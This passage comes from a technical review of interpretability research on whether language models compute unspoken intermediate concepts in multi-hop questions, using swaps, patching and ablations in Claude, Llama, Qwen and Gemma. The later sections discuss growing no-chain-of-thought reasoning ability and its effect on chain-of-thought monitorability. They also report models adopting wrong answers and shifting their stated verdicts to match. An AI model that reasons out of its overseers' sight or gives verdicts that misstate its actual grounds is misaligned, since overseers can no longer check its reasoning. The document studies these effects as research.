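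Directions trained with DAS often have this excess. For a set of movie reviews, one direction in a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the network's own effect rather than to have the largest possible effect. They also found learned directions that had an effect at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly because the patch changed where the model attended. They cite Grant and colleagues, who found that interventions can push a network into states outside its normal range and activate hidden pathways.

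In the cases researchers have checked, swapping a concept worked no more often than copying the whole activation. In Gemma, swapping the representation of the state or country at the city's name worked about as often as copying the city's entire activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, Merin got the new capital in 79% of pairs by replacing the country's representation and in 85% by copying the entire activation. These comparisons don't test the Claude results directly, but they make it less likely that successful swaps on two-hop questions depend on artificial pathways.

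A readout can identify a concept that the model isn't using. At the last token of Merin's prompts, a simple readout identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet copying the whole activation at that token from another prompt had no effect up to layer 20, so the model wasn't using the country at that token in those layers. Replacing only the country's representation had no effect either.

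### When the intervention changes the method

An intervention may also lead a model to solve the problem in a different way. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model added three-digit numbers in a written chain of thought. The researchers changed a number in one step and checked whether the next result changed to match.

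It did so in 39.3% of cases on average. The model may often not use its written steps because it has already computed the answer. Or it may normally use them, but detect the changed number and stop using it.

To separate the two, Kang and colleagues froze the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. For one step of the addition, the model followed the changed number in only 21.1% of cases when its attention was free to adapt, but in 73.3% when they imposed attention patterns from unaltered problems. With patterns from other altered problems, the rate was 14.7%, so freezing the attention doesn't by itself make the model follow a changed number. The model seems to have used the written step much more before the researchers interfered.

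Replacing activations in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the new result, while earlier or later replacements mostly left the original result unchanged. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check for inconsistencies, so an edit made after this check is more likely to work.

These experiments altered written numbers so that they contradicted the surrounding text, and a model may be less likely to detect a change to a hidden concept. If it does detect the change, the main effect would be to make swaps succeed less often than the model's normal reliance on the concept would suggest, because a model that does not use the altered concept will tend to keep its original answer. Researchers could test this by freezing the attention patterns during a concept swap.

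### More than one explanation can fit

Even without artificial pathways or changes of method, the same successful interventions may fit several accounts of what the model computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks on toy tasks, where researchers can list every candidate explanation. Several algorithms passed interchange tests perfectly, and several parts of the network could appear to encode the variables of a single algorithm.

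The problem also occurs in pretrained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative sets of neurons that could account for an answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. This is a reason to report swap results separately for confident and uncertain answers. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that circuit-level findings often don't hold under reasonable changes to the analysis.

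Researchers can narrow down the explanations for a successful concept swap by testing cases where those explanations predict different results. After a single swap, the model would answer "6" whether it uses the animal to find the number of legs or the direction already contains the answer. The two explanations make different predictions when the researcher changes the question, the layer or the token position. Each added test leaves fewer explanations that fit, but no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative.

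### Control and need

A successful swap shows that changing the concept is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the concept was necessary for the original answer. To test necessity, a researcher removes the concept and checks whether the model can still answer correctly.

The two tests can give different results when the model has more than one route to an answer. In the invented example below, one route goes through "spider" and the other is a shortcut from the prompt. Both routes add to the score of "8", and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Swapping "spider" for "ant" makes the first route add to the score of "6" instead, but the shortcut still adds to "8".

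| Contributions to "8" | Normal answer | After swapping "spider" for "ant" | After removing "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spider" 3, shortcut 2 | "8", by 5 to 0 | "6", by 3 to 2 | "8", by 2 to 0 |
| "Spider" 2, shortcut 3 | "8", by 5 to 0 | "8", by 3 to 2 | "8", by 3 to 0 |

The swap succeeds in the first case even though the model could have answered without the concept, and it fails in the second even though the concept supplied 40% of the score for "8". The Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku may resemble one of these cases, since Lindsey and colleagues found both a route through Texas and a direct route.

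Removing a concept is also hard to interpret, because other components may compensate. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which backup attention heads took over when researchers disabled the usual ones. If a model still answers "8" after researchers remove "spider", it may have used a shortcut all along, or it may have switched to a backup that it doesn't normally use. The result can also depend on the method of removal. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

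A swap removes one concept and inserts another, so it helps to test the two steps separately, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) did in five models. Adding the new concept without removing the old one brought the new answer into the top ten, but more often left the old answer there as well. Removing the old concept alone pushed its answer down, but brought the new answer into the top ten in only about 4–5% of trials. The full swap was best at promoting the new answer while displacing the old one. The drop after removal is some evidence that the original answers depended on the removed concepts. Removal alone rarely produced the new answers, which shows that they come from the inserted concept.

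In Claude, the best evidence of necessity concerns the J-space as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position over a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid simply deleting the answer. The heaviest version, which covered the widest band of layers, reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on their 50 two-hop prompts from near-perfect to almost zero. It disrupted ordinary text prediction much less.

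So on these questions the model could not compensate for losing so much of its J-space. But removing ten directions at every position removes much more than the intermediate concept. On the spider prompt, it might also remove "legs" or "number", which the model needs in order to understand the question. The experiment shows that two-hop answers depend on the J-space, but it can't show that a particular answer depends on "spider".

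### What the failures mean

Swaps succeeded on 70% of the two-hop prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The invented example shows why this isn't necessarily the share of such questions on which the models reason in steps rather than use shortcuts. Some successes may come from prompts where a shortcut would have been enough, and some failures from prompts where the concept contributed a lot, so the true share could be higher or lower.

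Copying the whole activation helps explain failures, because it replaces the concept even if the researcher's direction for it is poor. Zahedi and colleagues compared the two methods in Gemma on simpler questions that name the concept in the prompt, such as asking for the capital of a named country.

| Task | J-lens swap succeeded | Copying the whole activation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 73% | 99% |
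| Company behind a product | 45% | 95% |
| Antonym of a word | 0% | 80% |
| French translation of a word | 1% | 88% |

On the first task, copying the activation at the country's name nearly always worked, so almost all the failed swaps must have had some cause other than the model ignoring that activation. On the last two, swaps failed almost completely even though the model was using the word. By the time the J-lens could read most of these words at their own positions, later tokens had already used them. Zahedi and colleagues link this to words with many meanings, whose effects differ between contexts and partly cancel in the lens's average. When the capital and company swaps failed, the model usually kept its original answer, as it would if the edit were too weak.

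Copying transfers more than the concept, so its success rate is closer to an upper limit on how often a swap could succeed than to the share of answers that depend on the concept.

Claude's failures on two-hop questions could have the same causes. If a swap fails but copying the whole activation succeeds, the problem is probably the concept direction. If copying also fails, the concept may be somewhere else, or the model may reach the answer without using it. Merin recommends drawing conclusions from a failed intervention only when a comparable one has worked on a concept that the model is known to use. Until someone makes such comparisons for the failed Claude trials, those failures are compatible with both stepwise reasoning and shortcuts.

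### What a well-controlled swap supports

The weakest of the three claims about an intermediate concept is that researchers can decode it from the model's activations. A successful swap adds some support for this claim, because the swap would have done almost nothing if the activations had not contained "spider".

The second claim is that the model uses the concept. If the swap produces the predicted answer and swaps of unrelated concepts don't, then the concept direction can control the answer at those layers and positions. To show that the original answer depended on the concept, researchers also need to remove "spider" and find that the model no longer answers "8". If the model still answers "8", they need to check whether it compensated for the removal before concluding that the concept was unnecessary.

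The strongest claim is that the model derives the answer from the concept, and this also requires evidence about order. Concept swaps should start working at earlier layers than answer swaps, and the same concept should lead to different answers when the question changes. Sonnet 4.5 meets both conditions across groups of prompts. Given this and the arithmetic results, the best explanation for many of the successful trials is that the model derived the answer from the concept.

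The case is weaker for any single prompt, because the timing result is a median and doesn't establish the order of steps in each trial. On the spider prompt, Claude probably has a working route from "spider" to "8". The swap doesn't show whether the model also has a route from "webs" to "8", or which of the two contributes more to its normal answer.

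## When does an answer depend on the intermediate concept, and when not?

When researchers swapped the intermediate concept in Claude, most of the two-hop answers they tested changed. Other experiments on Claude show that a concept can be readable without affecting what the model writes, and that the model can use information that no readout of the J-space contains.

### The same concept in different tasks

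Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages without naming their languages. After a Spanish passage, they asked questions whose answers depend on the language and replaced the intermediate concept "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens. The model then identified the language as French. It gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author, "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. Across the eight passages, answers like these changed on essentially every trial.

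Two other tasks also require information about the passage's language, but the swap had almost no effect on them. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers inserted a French sentence and asked whether the passage changed language partway through, the model answered "Yes" with or without the swap. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the J-lens readouts for all the tasks, so the readouts did not show which answers depended on it.

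The test with the French sentence is less conclusive than the continuation test. A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts, so if both "Spanish" and "French" were represented at those tokens, two different languages were still represented there afterwards. The continuation test avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that the output was independent of the passage's language. The passage was unaltered, so the model could match its vocabulary and grammar without using the concept "Spanish" at the question's tokens.

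Even a series of intermediate results can be readable without affecting the text. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. As the model copied "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". These are the right values in the right order, but the model continued copying the sentence.

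The question can also determine whether a concept becomes readable. In one test, the model had to predict the next word of a passage and chose the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts for the passage. When the model had to give the next word's part of speech instead, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

Line lengths provide a more thorough test of this effect. To continue a text that has line breaks at a regular width, a model needs to keep track of how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues compared this task with two questions about the line length. Their swap exchanged every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. On one passage, the results were:

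| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readouts | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break near the right column | Line break in the same place |
| Give the line length | At 20 token positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The other eleven passages followed the same pattern. The question about the first letter is the most informative because the count appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, which makes it a true intermediate concept. For that question, the model had the count in its J-space at more positions than when it had to state the number.

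The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems, because a swap does almost nothing when neither concept is present. The stronger evidence is that the model placed its line breaks correctly while its J-space contained no readable count. Poor directions for numbers are unlikely to explain the missing count, because the lens could read such numbers when a question called for them, and swapping them changed the answers. The model evidently tracks line length in some other form and produces the number as a word only when a task requires reporting it or computing with it.

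### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested which of Sonnet 4.5's abilities depend on the J-space as a whole. They gave the model fourteen tasks under the same ablation that had nearly eliminated its correct two-hop answers.

Sonnet's scores stayed at or near normal on five tasks even under the heaviest version of the intervention: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, picking an answer out of a given passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). Sonnet did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5, whose J-space was intact, on seven others: two-hop questions, trivia questions (TriviaQA), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarising, and writing sonnets.

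The last two tasks both used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but in one the model had to answer at once and in the other it could write out its steps. Ablation damaged the direct answers much more. Suppose the problem is to find how many pencils remain after someone takes 5 from 3 boxes of 12. A model that answers directly has to carry the intermediate total, 36, in its activations. If it writes "36", later forward passes can read the number from the text, so losing the J-space does less harm.

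The tasks that survived and those that failed don't divide neatly into recall and reasoning. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, for example, but MMLU lists the possible answers. The ablation may therefore have impaired the model's ability to produce an answer more than its ability to recognise one. The researchers spared the words that the model was most likely to write next, but not those it might have been preparing to write several tokens later. This could explain some of the damage to translations and sonnets. It can't explain the GSM8K result, because written solutions survived better than direct answers despite being longer.

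On ordinary text, the ablated model stayed fluent but made less use of the context. In the published examples, the right next word depended on something the model had to infer, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech, or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model gave continuations that were plausible in many texts but didn't reflect that inference. The J-space seems to matter for using an inferred fact even when nobody has asked about it.

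### A decision made outside the J-space

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a case where deciding whether to trust an answer from another source doesn't depend on the J-space, although it seems like the kind of deliberate task that should. In one of their examples, a model has to evaluate 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator reports 137 instead of the correct 127. The model can adopt the reported answer, reject it or recalculate.

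The experiments covered more than ten million trials on twelve models from four families. Separate trials measured whether a model could judge a supplied answer correctly and whether it used that answer. Models often used wrong answers that they could correctly reject. On logic problems with a set of constraints, they adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them. On some scientific problems the rate reached 99.4%.

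Kawada and Kellis divided a Llama model's activations into a J-space part and a remainder to find what controlled whether the model adopted the supplied answer. None of the causal effect was in the J-space part. They reproduced this result in a Qwen model. The supplied answer began to determine the model's own answer at 79% of the network's depth in Llama and 81% in Qwen. The J-lens gives meaningful readouts at such depths in Claude, so depth alone probably doesn't explain why the effect was missing from the J-space.

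Researchers could also decode Llama's judgement of the supplied answer, but steering the model along the direction for that judgement had virtually no effect on its decision. In Gemma, steering along the corresponding direction did affect the decision. A model's stated verdict could even change afterwards to match an answer the researchers had altered, so the verdict isn't a reliable guide to why the model used the answer.

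This result is compatible with the two-hop experiments, because the calculator's 137 is in the prompt and so isn't an intermediate concept. Adopting it may require little more than copying. But the result weakens the broader claim that the J-space carries a model's flexible reasoning while automatic processing bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. Under that definition, adopting a wrong answer would count as automatic however deliberate it seems, and no experiment could refute the broader claim. To test it, researchers would need to say in advance which tasks should depend on the J-space.

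### How datasets exclude shortcuts

Another way to study intermediate concepts is to ask a model two-hop questions, forbid written reasoning, and count the right answers. This works on any model, including those whose activations outsiders can't inspect. But shortcuts can inflate the scores. If a model can answer 40 of 100 questions through direct associations, and can combine facts on only 6 of the other 60, it will score 46% even though it succeeds on just 10% of the questions that require two steps.

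Yang and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer by guessing a common answer, and questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. Developers rarely publish their training data, so a search for such pairs can only be approximate.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested the models themselves for shortcuts, using two extra prompts for each of 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It filtered the questions separately for each model, because one model may have learned a shortcut that another hasn't. It then checked whether each model could supply the separate facts. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model had to name John Lennon as the performer. If a model can supply both facts but can't answer the combined question, the failure is in combining them.

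Yang and colleagues found that the best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate concept was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. A single average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform. The difference between concept types resembles the swap results in Claude, where swaps worked most reliably between countries and poorly between number words, though the two patterns could have different causes.

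Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses a newer dataset that avoids shortcuts by joining largely unrelated facts. One of its two-hop questions is who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus an element's atomic number. The dataset also leaves out descriptions that work almost like names. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday would be closer to one hop than two.

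### Facts learned separately

Using invented facts rules out shortcuts from earlier training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then tested whether the models could name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

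The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to give the models a reason to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts. They recalled these facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but when they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In Llama and Qwen, the right answers were no more probable than answers taken at random from other test questions.

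The same models could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. For example, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

Success with facts from the same document may not involve an intermediate step. A model could learn to associate Russ with every name in that document and then pick the only city. The Python case is better evidence of an intermediate step, because no document in the original training could have linked the fictional Kevin to the creator of Python.

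Models can also fail when the prompt states every fact they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, even the largest models given the facts needed to work out a person's year of birth didn't reliably beat the 33.3% they could get by guessing among the three years given. An occasional higher score therefore doesn't show that a model can do the task dependably.

Balesni and colleagues warn against generalising from either kind of result. Someone who tested only real facts might mistake memorised answers for reasoning, and someone who tested only pairs of invented facts might conclude that models can't reason silently at all.

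### Finding the first fact in time

A forward pass goes through the layers once, in order. Suppose a model finds the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 but stores the fact about John Lennon's wife only in layer 10. By the time it has found "John Lennon", layer 10 has already run, so the model can't use the name to look up Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* is named after this problem.

If the model writes the name, the limit no longer applies, because the next forward pass starts at the first layer with "John Lennon" in its input. A longer prompt doesn't have this effect. Attention can carry "John Lennon" to later token positions, but a result from layer 20 is still available only to layers after 20.

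If a model stored each fact once, in a random layer, the two facts needed for a two-hop question would be in the right order half of the time. Balesni and colleagues therefore reasoned that if layer order were the only problem, two-hop accuracy should be about 50%, or higher if models store some facts more than once. Accuracy on pairs of invented facts was at chance, so something else must also have gone wrong.

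They checked this by controlling where Llama stored the facts. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. The model still performed close to chance. In another experiment, they added a training objective that encouraged the model to represent the intermediate concept at layer 10 of 32, which didn't help either.

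The second lookup may fail because the intermediate concept arrives in the wrong format. A model that trains on "Hay was born in Showing" learns to retrieve the city from the word "Hay" in its input. When "Hay" is the result of an earlier lookup, a later layer may represent it differently and fail to retrieve anything. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* supports this explanation. Its models could answer new two-hop questions only when they had practised using that kind of fact as the second hop. The problem went away when the study used a looped network, which runs activations through the same layers more than once, and also made the layers use matching formats. The Python question might have worked because original training gives a model many occasions to use "Python" as something it has inferred.

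The intermediate concept doesn't always become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that, at the last token of two-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer first became readable at layer 10.1 on average and the intermediate concept at layer 11.8. These averages don't show the order for any single question, but they are a reason not to infer a sequence of steps from readouts alone.

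### Two, three and more hops in recent models

Recent models do much better than those of 2024 on questions about facts from their original training. Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. No model scored much above chance on four-hop questions. Scores also depended on how well known the facts were. On a set of more familiar facts, Opus 4 reached 52% on two-hop questions, although Gemini's score fell slightly.

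Greenblatt also ran two tests that show how much accuracy can fall when a question needs a further step. In the easier one, models had to add two facts, such as somebody's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. A model can look up both facts in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of these sums right and Opus 4.5 got 86%. In the harder test, models had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, so they had to finish the addition before they could look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 36% and Opus 4.5's to 7%.

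Depth is not the only limit, though. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini's three-hop score from 18% to 34%. Filler adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps, but it may give the model more chances to retrieve each fact early enough.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, many of them newly written, so memorised answers are unlikely. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any of the 540 samples from each model. Several questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions identified the city in different ways.

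| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is an easy fact by itself, so the drop from 62% to 20% suggests that the additional step makes the question hard. However, each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question, not how many questions of the same length it could answer.

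Astra does better still when it doesn't have to recall anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a test in which models follow a chain of entries given in the prompt. Astra scored 100% on chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. So Astra can carry out ten dependent lookups without written steps, and its trouble with shorter chains of real facts probably comes from having to retrieve those facts from its parameters at the right time. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems similar to GSM8K, Astra scored 97% without written steps, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5.

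Broader tests support the same conclusion. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) covered 14 models and 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The follow-up study estimates eight minutes to an hour for Astra. This estimate is rough because Astra almost fully solved ten of the real benchmarks, and the researchers added ten imaginary, longer ones on which they assumed it would score zero.

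The improvement may partly come from a looped design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, discusses reports that Astra passes activations through some layers repeatedly. A loop would make the order of facts across layers matter less, since a fact stored in layer 10 becomes available again after the model has found the intermediate concept in layer 20. The comparison with Sol favours this explanation and reports that Astra's total depth is apparently still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So a moderate increase in depth could have a large effect if it lets the model search the same layers again.

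Better pretraining is another possible cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare looped and ordinary models that predict text equally well.

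Loops would also complicate the evidence for intermediate concepts. In an ordinary network, if a concept swap takes effect at earlier layers than an answer swap, the model probably used the concept first. A looped network runs the same layer both before and after it computes the concept, so researchers would have to record the pass as well as the layer of each swap.

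## What has been found in other model families?

In 2024, before Anthropic published its Claude experiments, several groups searched open-weight models, mostly versions of Meta's Llama, for the unspoken intermediate step in two-hop questions. The J-lens did not exist yet, so they used the logit lens or had the model describe its own activations. Since July 2026, other teams have fitted J-lenses to open models and repeated many of the Claude experiments, with mixed results.

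### Where the intermediate concept appears

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate concept is Stevie Wonder. They used the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to measure how probable the first token of Wonder's name was. They then changed the phrase so that it no longer described him, either by naming another song or by replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist", and checked whether the token was more probable with the original phrase. This would happen half the time by chance. Some of the same researchers later built the dataset that excludes shortcuts.

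At the best layer of the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, the original phrase scored higher in 71% of comparisons with another song and 63% of comparisons with another relation. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 76%. The comparison with another relation is stricter, because the title "Superstition" could raise the score for Wonder's name whichever relation the prompt uses. But both comparisons count any increase, however small, so Wonder's name could still be far down the ranking.

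In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that, at the last token of two-hop prompts, the intermediate concept's probability in Llama 2 7B peaked at an earlier layer, on average, than the answer's. The same order appeared when the prompt named the intermediate concept, so the order alone doesn't show that the model inferred anything.

The readouts were more informative when the model failed. When the model was asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, it answered "Italy" instead of "England". "Association football" appeared only weakly in the readout, and the model had apparently gone straight from the player to his nationality. When asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen, it stopped at the intermediate answer, "France". In a sample of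 200 two-hop examples, mistakes like the first made up 12% and mistakes like the second made up 36%.

Researchers may also see a different order depending on the token they examine. *Hopping Too Late* covers four Llama models and two from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released for scientific study. The researchers used Patchscopes, which has a model put an activation into words, at the end of the phrase describing the intermediate concept and again at the last token of the prompt. These are the results for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

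| Concept | Token position | Share of questions where it was readable | Average layer where it first became readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate concept | End of the description | 46% | 8.9 |
| Answer | Last token | 74% | 13.5 |
| Intermediate concept | Last token | 37% | 14.3 |

At the last token, the answer became readable slightly before the intermediate concept, much as *Layer-Order Inversion* found in Llama 3. But at the end of the description, the intermediate concept had become readable about five layers earlier. Someone who examined only the last token could wrongly conclude that the model found the answer first.

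When Llama 3 8B could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them, the intermediate concept was readable at the end of the description in 46% of cases, the same share as when it succeeded. But the concept became readable at layer 11.9 on average, three layers later than in the successful cases. This fits the idea that the model sometimes retrieves the first fact too late to retrieve the second.

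### Whether the answer depends on it

To test whether Llama 2 used the intermediate concept, Yang and colleagues nudged the activation in the direction that most increased the score of Wonder's name. They then checked whether the model's output became more like its output for the simpler prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did in 64% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model, 65% for the 13-billion and 61% for the 70-billion, where chance is 50%. The evidence for this second step was weaker than for the first, and was no stronger in the larger models.

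The averages combine types of question with very different results. When the prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the nudge helped in 82–89% of cases, depending on the model. However, the researchers measured only the direction in which the output would start to change after a tiny nudge, so their results can't be used to tell how many answers a larger edit would have changed.

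Li and colleagues made a larger edit, which removed the intermediate concept as the logit lens sees it. Let s be the list of logit-lens scores for the whole vocabulary at one layer. They made a new list, s*, in which the tokens of the intermediate concept had the lowest score in the vocabulary and all other scores stayed the same. They then changed the activation h to

h* = h + W_U⁺(s* − s)

Here W_U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix. There are many more tokens than entries in h, so usually no activation gives exactly the scores in s*. The formula finds the activation whose scores come closest.

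Making this edit somewhere between layers 15 and 20 lowered the probability of the right answer in both Llama 2 7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B. The same edit to randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the answers depended on the intermediate concept, although random tokens are a weak control. It predates the Claude swaps by two years.

Their next experiment came closer to a swap. Llama 2 had said that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin was from France. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator was the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. The researchers altered one attention block so that its output on this prompt matched its normal output on a prompt that named Poe. The model then answered "United States of America". It also changed its answer about where Dupin's creator died from Paris to Baltimore, the correct city. An edit that only inserted the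 answer "United States" would not explain the change to Baltimore.

The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the edits were less effective on average. The edits raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 799% on rephrasings of the same question, but by only 127% on different questions about the same intermediate concept.

*Hopping Too Late* tested whether failures occur because the second fact is stored in layers the model has already passed. In a method called back-patching, the researchers copied an activation from a later layer, reran the same prompt, and inserted the activation at the same token in an earlier layer. The earlier layers could then process a concept that the model had computed only in later layers. Depending on the model and token position, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the questions for which the model could recall both facts separately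 but had failed to combine them.

These percentages show what is possible with the best choice of layers, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some edits may have succeeded only because they disturbed the model in a way that happened to produce the right answer. Even so, the corrected answers required no new knowledge, since the edit used only activations from the same model and prompt.

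### The same concept in other languages, images and sounds

In Claude, the same features were active for an antonym question in English, French and Chinese. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concepts in several other model families, including models that take images or sound as input. They edited activations along the output directions of English words and checked whether this changed the model's response to a different kind of input.

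One of these experiments closely resembles the spider prompt. The researchers played 1,000 recordings of animals to SALMONN, a model that processes audio and text, and asked whether each animal was a mammal. Neither the question nor the answer named the animal. At layer 13, they subtracted the output direction for the animal's name and added the one for another animal. Replacing a mammal with a non-mammal made "yes" less likely, and the reverse edit made it more likely. However, the average probability of "yes" stayed above one half throughout, so the edits did not generally reverse the answers.

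Editing the activations for images had a clearer effect. The researchers gave the Chameleon model pictures containing two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with the direction for a third colour. At the best layers, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases. The untouched colour is a useful control because an edit that only made the model output "red" could have changed both answers. The model only had to name the colours, so this experiment doesn't test whether it could use the new colour to derive anything else.

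The results for tone were much weaker. When the researchers used the English words "good" and "bad" to make Llama 3 continue Spanish texts more positively, the average sentiment score rose from 0.143 to 0.159, a smaller change than the variation between repeated runs.

The study also suggests that the language of the readouts depends on the training data. Llama 3's intermediate layers were closer to English words even when it was processing Chinese. Baichuan-2 was trained mainly on Chinese, and its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese words even when it was processing English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced across languages, had no clearly dominant language. The English words that the J-lens finds in Claude may therefore reflect Claude's training data.

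Qwen seems to use a mixture of English and Chinese, as Nanda expected of Chinese models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes a prompt about the currency that the boot-shaped country used before 2002. The English word "Italy" was present in Qwen's J-space at 344 combinations of layer and token position, and the Chinese word for Italy at 102. Counting or swapping only the English word would miss part of the concept.

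Qwen's vocabulary also lets the J-lens find concepts that it might miss in other families. Some Chinese tokens express a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean". In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia report that these tokens appear in the readouts when Qwen processes ambiguous text, such as an isolated line of verse. When they pushed activations away from the tokens' directions, Qwen was less likely to notice the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." They call the result preliminary because they chose the prompts by hand and removing the directions had little effect. Nanda suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar concepts but no single token for them.

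### Dallas and the spider outside Claude

The Dallas result also holds in the other families described earlier. Zahedi and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma, *ADAG* steered Llama on the same question, and Merin changed Qwen's answers about capitals. Lindsey and colleagues' finding that an intermediate place can control the answer is therefore not specific to Claude. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the experiments on other models don't show whether those models have one too.

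*J-Space* reports that the logit lens also showed the concepts in the expected order in Gemma 3 4B on the spider prompt. "Spider" appeared among the lens's top words after layer 26, several layers later than in the J-lens readout, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. This test read out the concepts without swapping them.

### Repeating the Claude experiments in Qwen

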